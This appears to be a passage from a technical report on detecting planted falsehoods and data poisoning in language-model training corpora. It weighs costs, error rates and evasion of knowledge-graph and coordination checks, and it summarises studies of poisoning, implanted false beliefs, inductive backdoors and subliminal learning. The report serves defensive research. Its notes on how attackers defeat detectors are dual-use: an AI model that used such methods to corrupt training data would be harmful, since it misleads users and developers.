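| Extraction and linking | 160 million | 160 million | 70% | 652 | $32,000 |
| Lookup, keeping only contradictions | 160 million | 16 million | 40% | 261 | $10,000 |
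| Strong model reviews the contradictions | 16 million | 160,000 | 90% | 235 | $128,000 |

The name search should cost about $11,300, the cost of running simple rules on the crawl in *Olmo 3*. The classifier's cost assumes that it processes 70 documents per second on each GPU, as in *Essential-Web v1.0*. Extraction uses GPT-6 Luna, and the final review uses Claude Opus 5.5. The total is about $186,000, less than a tenth of the cost of running GPT-6 Luna on the whole corpus. Over two thirds of the total pays for Claude Opus 5.5, which reads fewer than one in 600 documents.

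Multiplying the recall of each stage gives an overall recall of 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.23, so the check misses more than three quarters of the planted documents. Making the first two stages perfect would raise overall recall only to 25%, while raising the lookup's recall from 40% to 60% would bring it to 35%. For this check, money is better spent on a fuller reference graph than on a better classifier.

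Precision is still poor. Only about one in 680 of the remaining documents is planted, even though the example assumes the lookup wrongly contradicts just 10% of sound documents. Paying people $40 an hour to spend five minutes on each flagged document would cost over $500,000, more than all the computing.

A developer could cut the cost of extraction further by running a small model on its own hardware. *TaxCE* (2026), which describes a system for building topic hierarchies, used a local model with 3 to 4 billion parameters to process a million documents in under 10 hours on one mid-range GPU. It called a stronger commercial model only about 140 times, regardless of corpus size. A fact check couldn't keep the number of calls fixed in this way, because the number of contradictions grows with the corpus.

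### Choosing what to check

The example chose documents by topic, which makes sense when some falsehoods could do much more harm than others. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, selecting pages labelled as mathematics kept only 0.5% of the crawl but included about 98% of the pages from known mathematics sites. Medicine would probably need a larger share because it is a broader subject. An attacker can avoid this kind of check by picking a topic that isn't on the list.

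Within a topic, an index like the one by Kandpal and colleagues could show which facts appear in little text. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 training documents were relevant, and over 55% when 10,000 were. A few planted pages could easily outnumber the true ones on a subject with only ten documents, so it may make sense to check thinly covered drugs before well-covered ones such as aspirin.

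Another option is to choose sources by how easily outsiders can add to them. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives the reasons for its division of the Pile, some of which appear here:

| Source | Category | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Stable | The US National Library of Medicine regulates it |
| Project Gutenberg | Stable | Nobody can alter books published a century ago |
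| Wikipedia | Stable | Other users police the edits |
| Books3 | Stable | Members of an invitation-only site voted on uploads |
| Common Crawl | Vulnerable | Many sites have unverified origins |
| OpenWebText | Vulnerable | Reddit votes are the only moderation |
| YouTube subtitles | Vulnerable | Anyone can upload a video with any subtitles |

A "stable" dataset can still be inaccurate or vulnerable to tampering. Old books contain outdated medicine, and Alber and colleagues acknowledge that a well-timed edit could get into a copy of Wikipedia and that vandalism of less popular articles may go unnoticed. They also count user votes as adequate moderation for Books3 but not for OpenWebText, so the classification is partly a matter of judgement.

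The larger problem is that the division barely reduces the amount of checking for a modern corpus. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3's data pool, according to Graf and colleagues, and all of those in two other well-known corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. A developer would have to divide the web pages further, for instance by first checking the 3.4% that carry comments, but that would still miss sites the attacker owns.

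Checking only recent changes works well once a developer has checked the older text. If 104 crawl snapshots were equal in size, the newest would hold about 1% of the text, and much of that would be unchanged from earlier snapshots. Comparing versions could also reveal a lapsed domain whose content suddenly changed. For Wikipedia, the developer could wait a few weeks after a snapshot and then remove any edits that editors had since undone. These methods don't help with falsehoods already in the older text.

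A random sample is nearly useless for finding a small campaign. With 250 planted documents among 3.15 billion, a sample of a million has about an 8% chance of containing even one. If none were found, the corpus could still contain as many as roughly 9,500 planted documents, at 95% confidence. But a sample is the best way to measure false alarms, and a sample of the documents that the name search discarded would show what the search misses. Checking a million documents would cost only about $16,000, even with Claude Fable 5.2.

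### Before training, during fine-tuning or on answers

A developer can also check the much smaller set of examples used for fine-tuning, or the finished model's answers. The costs below assume a billion tokens of fine-tuning data and 100 million 500-token answers a day. They cover reading and extraction, except for the lower pretraining figure, which is the cost of the staged medical check.

| Where to check | Approximate cost | What it can still prevent | What it leaves |
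|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | $186,000 (staged) to $2 million (GPT-6 Luna on everything) | The model learning the falsehood in pretraining | False pages that a chatbot finds by searching |
| Fine-tuning data | $16,000 with Claude Fable 5.2 | The model learning falsehoods from these examples | Falsehoods from pretraining |
| Answers | $10,000 a day with GPT-6 Luna, or $3.7 million a year | Users seeing a falsehood, whatever its source | The falsehood in the model's weights |

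Checking before training has the most lasting effect. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without text on dangerous biology resisted learning it even after further training on up to 300 million tokens about it. But they had removed most of a topic, and removing a few false claims may not work as well. The models could also use the missing information when it appeared in their prompt, so cleaning the corpus doesn't protect a chatbot from poisoned search results.

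If planted text is found late, repairing the model may require training it again from scratch, as Graf and colleagues note. One training run of O'Brien and colleagues' fairly small model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, took about 15,600 GPU-hours, more than five times as long as filtering the data.

Some developers end pretraining with a shorter phase on selected, higher-quality text. O'Brien and colleagues used 50 billion tokens for this phase, a tenth as many as in the main phase, and filtered them separately. A developer could afford to extract claims from every document in a phase this small, since it would cost about $10,000 at GPT-6 Luna's prices.

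Fine-tuning data is small enough for the best available model to read all of it, and there is little reason not to. But clean fine-tuning examples don't reliably undo what the model learned earlier.

Checking answers is the only one of the three that medical fact-checking systems have been tested on. It catches falsehoods from training, search and hallucination, but the cost continues for as long as people use the model, and each check delays a reply. If the developer releases the weights, anyone who runs the model can also leave the check out.

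Developers can still use a model's false answers to help clean the next corpus. If a model repeatedly generates the false claim that a certain drug cures shingles, the developer can use an entity index to find every training document that mentions both the drug and shingles, then check those few thousand pages with a strong model for well under $100.

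## Telling planted falsehoods from ordinary errors

Suppose a developer checks 10 million passages, and 100 of them contain a planted falsehood. The screen by Alber and colleagues had a recall of 0.919, and its published results imply that it flagged about 56% of harmless passages. At those rates, it would flag about 92 planted passages and 5.6 million harmless ones. The table shows how far the false-positive rate would have to fall before the flags became useful.

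| False-positive rate | Planted passages flagged | Sound passages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 92 | 5.6 million | 1 in 61,000 |
| 1% | 92 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 92 | 10,000 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.001% | 92 | 100 | About half |

For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate has to be roughly the recall times the base rate. Here that is 0.919 × 0.00001, or about 1 in 109,000. Raising recall to 100% would catch only eight more planted passages. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor.

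Alber and colleagues tested the screen on text that language models had generated, so applying these rates to web pages is an assumption, and the screen would probably do worse there.

Even a perfect fact-checker would not separate planted falsehoods from ordinary errors. *Continually self-improving AI* reports errors in roughly 1.81% of documents. If the same share of these passages contained ordinary errors, the checker would flag 181,000 of them along with the 100 planted ones.

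### Contradictions that nobody planted

Many passages that conflict with a graph aren't even mistaken. The examples in this table are invented, apart from the coach:

| Kind | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated fact | An article from 2022 names Ron Rivera as the coach of the Washington Commanders | The article's date |
| Fiction | In a novel, Franz Liszt is born in Vienna | The type of page |
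| Satire | "Regulators approve aspirin for the treatment of Mondays" | The site and its other articles |
| Debunking | A fact-check quotes the claim that aspirin cures shingles | Whether the author accepts the claim |
| Typing error | A biography gives Liszt's year of birth as 1881 instead of 1811 | The other dates on the page |
| Scientific dispute | A new trial finds that a drug helps with a disease for which guidelines advise against it | The quality of the trial, and later trials |

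Only the typing error is clearly a false statement that the author presents as true. Page-type labels, like those in *Essential-Web v1.0*, could help filter out fiction, but satire would be harder to separate because it imitates news.

Contradictions are also common in carefully edited text. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, measured how often English Wikipedia contradicts itself. They randomly sampled 700 short factual statements from its articles. CLAIRE, a system built on a language model, searched the rest of Wikipedia for conflicting passages and flagged 44 of the statements. People confirmed 23 of the 44 as real contradictions.

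That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%, which would be 37.6 million to 121.9 million statements across the whole encyclopaedia. The real rate of contradictions is probably higher, since CLAIRE can miss some. But when two statements conflict, one may well be right, so the share of false statements could be lower.

In the same figures, CLAIRE wrongly flagged 21 of the other 677 statements, which suggests a false-positive rate of about 3%. That is far lower than 56%, but still about 3,000 times the rate needed in the example above.

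With CLAIRE's help, Semnani and colleagues also collected 331 contradictions and sorted them by type. Of these, 54.7% involved numbers, and 23% were off by one, often in a date. In one numerical contradiction, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but the birth date in Costa's own article makes him 34. A table of French dukes dated one title to 1492, the year its holder was born, but he received it in 1515.

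Errors such as a duke's title misdated by 23 years look like slips, because an attacker who wants to change what a model recommends has little reason to plant them. A developer could therefore give less weight to wrong dates and small numerical differences, except in drug doses, where one misplaced decimal point can do real harm.

CLAIRE's false alarms show how much context a check needs. It flagged two articles as inconsistent because one gives Jonathan Browning's birth year as 1859 and the other gives 1805 for a gunsmith of the same name. Both are correct, because the gunsmith was the younger man's father. CLAIRE also raised false alarms over rounded numbers, translated album titles and statements about what someone believes.

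The crowdworkers in the study, all with graduate degrees, spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each statement, even though CLAIRE had already gathered the evidence for them. At that pace, people would need about 10,800 hours to review 100,000 flagged passages.

### The same false claim in many documents

A developer can learn more from the flags by examining them together. In the example, the odds that a random passage was planted are about 1 to 100,000. A flag from a check with a 1% false-positive rate multiplies those odds by 92 (0.919 / 0.01), to about 1 to 1,100. Other evidence would have to multiply the odds by another 1,100 to make them even. With a 56% false-positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds by only 1.6, so reaching even odds would depend almost entirely on other evidence.

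The most obvious evidence is repetition. Suppose 200,000 documents mention both shingles and a certain drug, and that in older, checked text about one such document in 100,000 wrongly states that the drug cures shingles. The developer would expect two errors but finds 250. If the errors were independent, the probability of finding at least that many would be roughly

e^(−2) × 2^250 / 250! ≈ 10^(−418)

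so chance is out of the question. Far smaller groups would stand out too. Even if the developer tested a billion different claims, each with two expected errors, chance would be unlikely to produce a single group of 16 or more.

However, web pages copy from each other, so their errors are not independent. Suppose the expected number of original errors about the drug is 0.1, and each ends up on 20 pages on average. The developer would still expect two pages with the error. But if one original error in 100 spreads to 250 pages or more, the probability of finding a group of pages that large is about 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. Among a million such claims, innocent copying would produce about a thousand groups as large as the suspicious one.

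The important count is how many times someone introduced the error independently, and the number of pages is a poor guide to that. Two hundred and fifty differently worded versions that survive deduplication are stronger evidence of planting than 250 copies. They aren't proof, because people also retell mistakes in their own words, and some sites use language models to rewrite other sites' articles.

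The graph may also be wrong. If 250 recent pages all name the same new coach and the graph lists someone else, the coach has probably changed. A linking mistake can also look like a campaign. Before treating a large group as suspicious, the developer should recheck the graph's entry and the link. This takes little work, since one check covers the whole group.

### Signs of a coordinated campaign

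Shared wording, timing and links can help separate a campaign from independent mistakes. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) calls it a strong signal of coordination when a cluster of accounts on X and TikTok shares the same complex narrative simultaneously. But an attacker who knows this can stagger the posts.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested how reliable such signals are. They collected about 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025, and added invented campaigns by 5 to 20 fake channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each fake channel, plus either one or four that pushed a made-up story. Five detectors scored every channel by how much it had in common with others. The table gives the AUROC for telling campaign channels from real ones.

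| Signal | Works on | AUROC | Fails or weakens on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Same link | Posts with a shared link | 1.00 | Posts without one | No use |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes of each other | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | Reworded posts about a named organisation | 0.86–0.93 | Vague stories without names | 0.74–0.80 |
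| Similar meaning | Four story posts a day | 1.00 | One vague story post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

An attacker with a language model can reword posts, stagger them and drop the links with almost no effort, which defeats the first three signals. Similarity of meaning remained much more reliable, even when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

The last score in the table looks good, but real channels far outnumber campaign channels, so most of the channels flagged can still be real. For the quiet campaigns, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. In the hardest of these cases, catching 80% of the campaign channels meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of the real ones. The share was 29% among channels that collect open-source intelligence, because many of them relay reports from the same agencies. The detector flagged 30% of one group of political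 channels, 2% of another and none of a third. Some of the groups were very small, but a developer who deleted everything such a detector flagged could remove more of one side of a political argument than the other.

Triples might group planted text better than these detectors do, because a false claim should become the same triple whatever its wording or language. This depends on extraction and linking, which still miss a lot, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test the idea.

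They repeated the test in a simulation where a language model also wrote all the background posts. Every detector failed, with AUROCs of about 0.6 at best, because the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones. The simulation exaggerates the problem, but similarity could become a weaker signal as language models write more of the web.

Some simulated channels outside the campaign repeated its story in their own words, and the detector flagged many of them as suspects. Real websites whose owners believed a planted claim would presumably look just as suspicious.

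Another possible sign is a site's sudden appearance. In August 2026, a site called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy appeared and published 124 reports in nine days, according to a Guardian count cited by Gizmodo. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* adds that 73 reports appeared within two days and that none had a byline. The site's reports covered questions such as whether Israel was deliberately starving people in Gaza, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026).

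A training corpus may not preserve this pattern. A crawler records when it saved a page, which can be long after publication. An honest organisation that moves its archive to a new web address also seems to publish hundreds of pages at once. Publication dates on the pages help, but an attacker can fake them.

Campaigns may use several sites. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that one team built nine websites with content designed for AI platforms to pick up. Shared servers, page templates or registration details could connect sites like these, although ordinary newspaper chains share these too. Such details can't connect planted comments, which sit on unrelated people's websites. A developer would have to separate the comments from the rest of each page, then group them by claim. Graf and colleagues note that current curation mostly handles whole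 documents and does not distinguish comments from the main text.

Any method that depends on repetition will miss a falsehood that appears only once in the corpus. *From Repetition to Recognition* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of finding disinformation narratives, the general messages behind individual claims. Clustering needs several similar claims to form a group, whereas graph-based methods can derive a narrative from a single claim, as they did for 30% to 62% of the narratives they produced. Two annotators, who could not see how often each narrative occurred, recognised many of these single-claim narratives as disinformation, evidently because they knew the stories from elsewhere. The study was only a pilot, but it suggests that a developer should also compare the corpus with falsehoods already known from elsewhere.

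### Scoring whole sources

If many of a site's statements contradict the graph, a developer has reason to distrust the rest, including those the graph can't check. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes a scoring system built on this idea at Google. A site's score is the estimated probability that a fact it gives is correct.

The main difficulty is that most wrong triples come from the extraction software, not from the page. In the paper's example, four web pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two falsely give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extractors process the pages and together report "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, so a simple count would produce a tie.

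To break the tie, the system first works out what each page really states. Every extractor gets a vote that depends on its reliability:

| | Extractor 1 | Extractor 2 | Extractor 3 | Extractor 4 | Extractor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of extracting a triple that is on the page (R) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Probability of extracting one that is not (Q) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
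| Vote if it extracts the triple, ln(R / Q) | +4.6 | +3.9 | +2.8 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Vote if it doesn't, ln((1 − R) / (1 − Q)) | −4.6 | −0.7 | −4.5 | −0.2 | 0 |

On the first page, extractors 1 to 4 report "USA", for a total of 11.7. Only extractor 5 reports "Kenya". Its vote of zero and the others' negative votes add up to about −10. A total of x corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) if both possibilities start out equally likely, so the page almost certainly states "USA", and the fifth extractor's mistake doesn't count against it.

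The system then estimates which value is true. If every page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page that states a value multiplies that value's odds by 10 × 0.6 / 0.4, or 15. If four pages state "USA" and two state a different value, "USA" has a 99.5% probability of being true. The system then updates each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it states, re-estimates the extractors, and repeats the process.

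Dong and colleagues ran this on 2.8 billion triples that 16 extractors had found on more than 2 billion pages. About 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites had at least five triples that the system considered correctly extracted, enough for a usable score. These were about a fifth of the websites but at most 6% of the pages.

The team manually checked 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial. For example, most triples from a site about Hindi films were statements that the films were in Hindi. Popularity is a poor substitute for accuracy, since all 15 gossip sites in another sample scored in the bottom half, although 14 of them were among the top 15% of websites by PageRank.

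None of this involved an attacker, and the method has several weaknesses against one:

- If the campaign has more pages than honest authors do, it wins the vote. With four true pages and five false ones in the example above, the odds would be 15 to 1 in favour of "Kenya".
- Copies count as separate votes. Dong and colleagues list copy detection across billions of sources as an open problem.
- A site can earn a high score with harmless facts. An altered copy of Wikipedia with two false statements in every hundred would have an accuracy of 98%.
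- A planted comment benefits from the good score of the website it appears on. Scoring comments separately would leave too few triples for each, since 74% of pages had fewer than five even as a whole.

A reference graph can help with the first weakness by giving the system a better starting point. When Dong and colleagues set the initial accuracies using Freebase, a general graph, the average squared error in the estimated probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the labels for this test, so the real improvement may be smaller. A developer could also hold the values of facts in a trusted graph fixed, so that no number of pages could outvote them. The vote would still decide facts that the graph lacks.

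More recently, companies have sold source ratings that people assign by hand. NewsGuard's *Detox Your AI* offers reliability ratings for 35,000 news and information sources, for use in model training and search. Human raters can notice a fake think tank even if its site has no triples to check, but 35,000 is under 1% of the number of websites Dong and colleagues scored automatically.

### Lists of known falsehoods

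A graph of true facts often contains nothing about an invented story, such as the claim mentioned earlier that Ukrainian officials mined cryptocurrency at state power plants. A list of known falsehoods can cover some of these stories because it contains the false claims themselves.

Many fact-checkers publish their verdicts in ClaimReview, a standard format that records the claim, who made it and the fact-checker's rating. ClaimsKG is a knowledge graph made from published fact-checks. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) uses a related public collection, the Fact-Check Insights database from the Duke Reporters' Lab, to gather false claims in English, Spanish and Hindi. The paper notes that fact-checking data mixes honest errors with deliberate falsehoods, so a match doesn't show that someone planted the claim. Its method groups similar claims and drops isolated ones to focus on larger narratives.

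NewsGuard sells a more detailed list. According to NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints Process*, analysts monitor news sites, state media and known publishers of false claims. They add a claim only if credible evidence shows that it is clearly false, and several editors review each entry. Each entry includes web addresses and excerpts where the claim appears, search terms, and the claim's origin and start date. These details would help with grouping, since a developer could compare the start date with the dates of suspicious pages.

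All such lists have two limitations. The first is delay, because someone has to notice a claim and investigate it. NewsGuard says in *False Claim Fingerprints* that it flags high-risk claims before any public reporting or fact-check 73% of the time. If the seller's figure is right, free lists based on published fact-checks would lag on most of these claims. Delay matters less for training than for a chatbot's live answers, because a developer can compare an old corpus with the newest list just before each training run, though the most recent pages would still be the least protected.

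The other limitation is that fact-checkers concentrate on claims that are spreading widely or could do obvious harm, and NewsGuard gives priority to topics such as health, politics and climate change. Fact-checkers may never notice a false side effect of a rarely used drug that someone plants in a few hundred comments. A claim's absence from a list is therefore very weak evidence that it is true.

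Matching the list against a corpus also returns every page that discusses a listed falsehood, and the closest match will often be a fact-check. Unless the extractor has recorded that the author rejects the claim, a developer could delete the corrections along with the falsehoods.

### Contradiction and intent

A knowledge graph can show that a statement conflicts with one of its entries. If the entry is correct and the software has interpreted the sentence correctly, the statement is false. Repetition, timing and links between sites can be evidence of coordination, but proving intent usually requires evidence from outside the text.

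For the Hanover Institute, that evidence was financial. Columbia Journalism Review cites a researcher's finding that an advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. In another case, the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that the political consultant Brad Parscale told a reporter he was using front websites to influence chatbots and that his public filings as a foreign agent disclosed the work.

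Neither discovery depended on finding a false statement, and a graph might not have found many. One of the nine websites that Axios describes argues that the designation of Hamas as a terrorist group "reflects global consensus". A graph could list the governments that have made the designation, but it couldn't settle whether they amount to a consensus. A deliberate campaign can therefore contain few checkable falsehoods, and a falsehood that a graph does find may be an innocent typing error.

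A planted error and an honest one with the same wording affect the model being trained in the same way. A developer who finds a dangerously wrong dose on 250 pages has good reason to act without knowing who wrote it. Intent matters more for deciding where to look next, because someone who planted one falsehood may have planted others that the graph can't contradict.

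## Manipulation that a knowledge graph cannot detect

Training text can change a model's answers without contradicting any entry in the reference graph. It may concern a subject the graph doesn't cover, promote an opinion, mislead with true statements, or influence the model through patterns that make no factual claim. A larger graph would help only in the first case.

### New events, obscure people and local facts

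Suppose a web page falsely claims that a small town closed its waterworks in March after inspectors found lead in the supply. The graph may have an entry for the town with its population and coordinates, but probably nothing about the waterworks. The check would then return "unknown", as it would for nearly every true sentence in the local newspaper. Claims about a person with no entry, or an event more recent than the graph's last update, would get the same result. The training data probably also contains little true text about such subjects, so it has less to counteract a false claim about them than one about the capital of France.

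Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, compared how readily a model learns false details about well-known and obscure topics. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on accurate articles in which they had changed one detail, such as a date, place or name. The articles covered ten pairs of topics, each with a well-known and an obscure member of the same field, such as the chipmakers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. With 200 altered samples, the error rate on the changed detail rose by 34.9 percentage points for well-known topics and 53.6 for obscure ones. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.3 to 67.6 in the runs on well-known topics.

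Churina and colleagues found the opposite, that common facts shifted more than specialised ones. The effect may therefore depend on which facts are tested. Even Lattice Semiconductor has a Wikipedia article, and neither study covered anything as obscure as a small town's waterworks.

For new events, the best evidence comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They wanted to know how firmly a developer can implant a false belief in a model on purpose. For each of 24 false claims, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Others concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. (Indonesia in fact joined that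 month.)

Most of the false beliefs survived when the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements in a smaller model. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about slightly earlier events. The original training data contained nothing that contradicted the newest claims.

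Some of these claims already seemed plausible to the model before any fine-tuning, because the true events had been surprising. It also typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to produce a false belief, which is a lot for one claim about one town.

When the graph lacks the facts needed to check a claim, the natural alternative is to search for text. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the graph first. It fetches the DBpedia triples around a claim's entities and gives the five most relevant to a language model. If the model classifies them as insufficient to settle the claim, the system searches the web and repeats the judgement with the five best snippets. The table shows how well GPT-4o mini sorted 1,000 claims from FEVER, a benchmark based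 on Wikipedia, into supported and refuted.

| Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
| DBpedia only | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| Web search only | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| DBpedia, then web search | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.917 |

Web search made up for most of what DBpedia lacked. Adding the graph to web search improved F1 by less than a point, so the graph's main benefit here was to reduce the number of searches. In one configuration, the system needed the web for only about 23% of claims.

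We can infer little about the waterworks from these results, though. Kolli and colleagues left out the FEVER claims labelled "not enough information", and they acknowledge that their system assumes the evidence exists somewhere. When they put those claims back, accuracy fell from 93% to 70%. Some of the labels were arguably wrong, since at least one of two annotators accepted the system's evidence for over 70% of a sample of 150 such claims. But FEVER claims are about things in Wikipedia, whereas nobody publishes a denial of a lead scare that never happened. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) has an AI agent search a graph and the web together, but it too allows only the labels "supported" and "refuted".

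Searching a closed collection of trusted text would keep the planted page out of the evidence, but the collection probably won't include the town either. Many local facts are also harder to check because they appear only in languages with little text online. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested language models as fact-checkers on 61,500 claims in 30 languages and found them notably weak in underrepresented languages.

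### Preferences, blame and forecasts

One text that Graf and colleagues planted in their experiments includes "Citroen is the better brand for rural driving and rough roads." A knowledge graph can hold Citroën's founder, headquarters and models, but it has no entry that this sentence could contradict.

Claim extraction might remove a manipulative sentence before the knowledge graph lookup. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes Claimify, an extractor that first uses a language model to identify which sentences contain verifiable content. It drops sentences that have none and rewrites mixed ones to keep only the verifiable part. This suits fact-checking, but it would discard manipulation contained in the unverifiable part and keep the harmless remainder.

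Some of the planted preferences came with checkable reasons. For example, another text by Graf and colleagues claims that most top cargo carriers use only Boeing aircraft. A graph listing every airline's fleet could test this, but only if the check could count across airlines and decide which ones are "top". The praise for Citroën's comfort and stability includes no comparable claim to check.

A sentence can combine facts that a knowledge graph can confirm with blame that it cannot check. In "The fires spread because ministers had cut the ranger service," a graph might confirm the fires and the cuts, but the accusation depends on the word "because". The false posts about the Australian bushfires worked partly this way. The number of arson arrests could be checked, but a triple could not settle the wider claim that arsonists were to blame for the fires. After training on these posts, models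 brought up arson unprompted. Of their 15 false claims about arrests, 13 came in response to the ten of Tian and Rizoiu's twelve prompts that did not mention arson. Seven of nine answers to requests for a public briefing included the false claim about arrests.

A forecast such as "the country will run out of gas by 2029" cannot conflict with any record until 2029, long after a model has trained on it.

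If a developer can't judge a text's claims, the next best option is to judge its source. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists several kinds of record for this, including metadata, digital signatures and hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Changing a file changes its hash, so a developer could notice that someone had altered a dataset after its release. A signature can show who issued a document, but neither a hash nor a signature shows that the issuer was honest. An anonymous comment under a blog post has no signature to check.

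Graf and colleagues propose three measures aimed at comments:

- Remove comments before extracting the text of a page, or filter them separately.
- Flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or give them less weight.
- Compare snapshots of the same page and treat newly added comments as a higher risk.

They didn't test any of these. The first would be easy on a news site but unworkable on a forum, where the content consists of comments. None of the three would stop an attacker from publishing the same opinions on their own website.

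Developers still have a good reason to keep track of sources, because models don't seem to. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to cite real, respected institutions, invented ones, or none at all. The choice made little difference to how well the model learned the false claim.

Coordination is another clue, but a weaker one for opinions than for false facts. Thousands of people sincerely prefer Citroën, and car dealers post about it for a living, so a developer can't easily tell how many pro-Citroën pages to expect. The website's operator can spot coordination more easily because it can see the accounts and how fast they post. WordPress ran on 85.2% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' scan, so better default settings in WordPress could reach much of the web.

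### True statements chosen to mislead

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) gives an example of what it calls a half-truth. A government claims that unemployment has fallen to its lowest level in 50 years and that this shows its policies are working. The official rate of 3.5% is indeed a 50-year low, but most of the new jobs are part-time or gig work, and the figures no longer count many people who have given up looking for work.

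A check against a graph with labour statistics would mark the statement about the rate as supported. For a developer, that is worse than "unknown", because it makes the page look more reliable, and the whole site too if the developer scores sources.

Tang and colleagues built a system called TRACER, which takes a claim that an ordinary fact-checker has already judged and reconsiders it:

1. A trained model sorts the evidence into sentences that the claim already reflects and sentences that it leaves out.
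2. A language model infers the message that the claim is meant to convey, here that the economy is doing well.
3. The system works out what has to be true for that message to hold, and looks for omitted evidence that bears on it.
4. If the omitted evidence undermines the message, the verdict changes to "half-true" or "false".

TRACER was tested on claims rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. Adding TRACER to HiSS, a fact-checker that splits claims into smaller ones, raised accuracy from 78.3% to 81.9%. Across the systems tested, it raised the F1 score for half-truths by up to 16 points.

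The improvement is real, but the test is very different from checking a training corpus. Of the 2,000 test claims, 1,501 were false, so a program that always answered "false" would have been right 75% of the time. Only 93 claims were true, too few to show how often TRACER would wrongly flag honest writing. That error rate matters a great deal for web text, because every true sentence leaves something out. The evidence also came from PolitiFact's own articles, where a journalist had already tracked down the missing context, whereas a system checking web pages would have to find it.

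The selection can also happen across documents. A corpus might contain 300 short pages, each accurately reporting one patient's bad reaction to a certain drug, and no such pages about its equally risky rival. TRACER would have no basis for flagging any of these pages. If a reference graph listed similar side effects for both drugs, a developer could compare that with how often the corpus mentions them for each drug and notice the imbalance. But honest coverage is lopsided too, because newspapers write about the drug in the current lawsuit and a patients' group for one drug has no reason to discuss the other. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a comparison can detect a manipulation campaign.

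For *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) wrote 90 personal details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each detail was harmless and did not uniquely identify Hitler. A model fine-tuned to give these details as answers to questions took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In another experiment, a model trained to give outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century.

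Checking the first dataset against a graph would reveal no contradictions. Many people like Wagner, and the answers don't name the person they describe, so there is no entity to link. The only promising check is to read the details together. A strong language model that saw all 90 at once would probably recognise that they describe Hitler, and a developer could try this on fine-tuning data. It would be harder in a pretraining corpus, where the details could be scattered across 90 unrelated documents among billions of others. But they would also be heavily diluted there, and the experiments don't show whether the effect would survive.

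### Triggers and hidden patterns

Lists of numbers can change a model's behaviour even though they contain no claims to check against a knowledge graph. An extractor would return nothing from "845, 778, 982" because it has no subject or relation. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes this effect, called subliminal learning. Researchers instruct one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. Experiments have found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two small open models.

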